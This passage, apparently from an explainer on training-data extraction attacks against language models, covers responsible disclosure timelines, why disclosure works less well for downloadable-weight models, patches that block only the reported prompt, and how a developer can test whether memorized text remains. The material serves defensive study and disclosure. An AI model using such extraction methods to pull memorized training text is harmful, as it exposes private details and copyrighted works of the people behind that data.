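The measurements are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the layers. A developer can use a matching filter to protect one known novel. Private details that nobody has identified need protection before or during training.

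### Disclosure and patches

Before publishing a way to extract training data, researchers usually describe the attack privately to the company behind the model, say when they plan to publish, and give the company time to respond. They commonly wait 90 days, as in the ChatGPT and book studies. The practice comes from software security, where a fixed deadline gives the company time to repair a flaw and a reason not to ignore it. Ippolito and colleagues sent their paper to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

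This works less well for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have. Nazare and colleagues did not make a formal disclosure, because all the models they tested had downloadable weights and the weakness was a general result of multilingual training.

A patch for an extraction attack may block only the prompt that researchers reported, as OpenAI's filter for repeated tokens did. The memorized text then stays in the model, where another prompt or fine-tuning might still extract it, whereas a software patch normally removes the faulty code.

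The company can check whether a patch has done more than that. It has the weights, so it can prompt the model with each leaked passage's true opening, and with translations of that opening, and calculate the probability of the rest of the passage before and after the patch. If the probabilities have not fallen, the model still has the text memorized.
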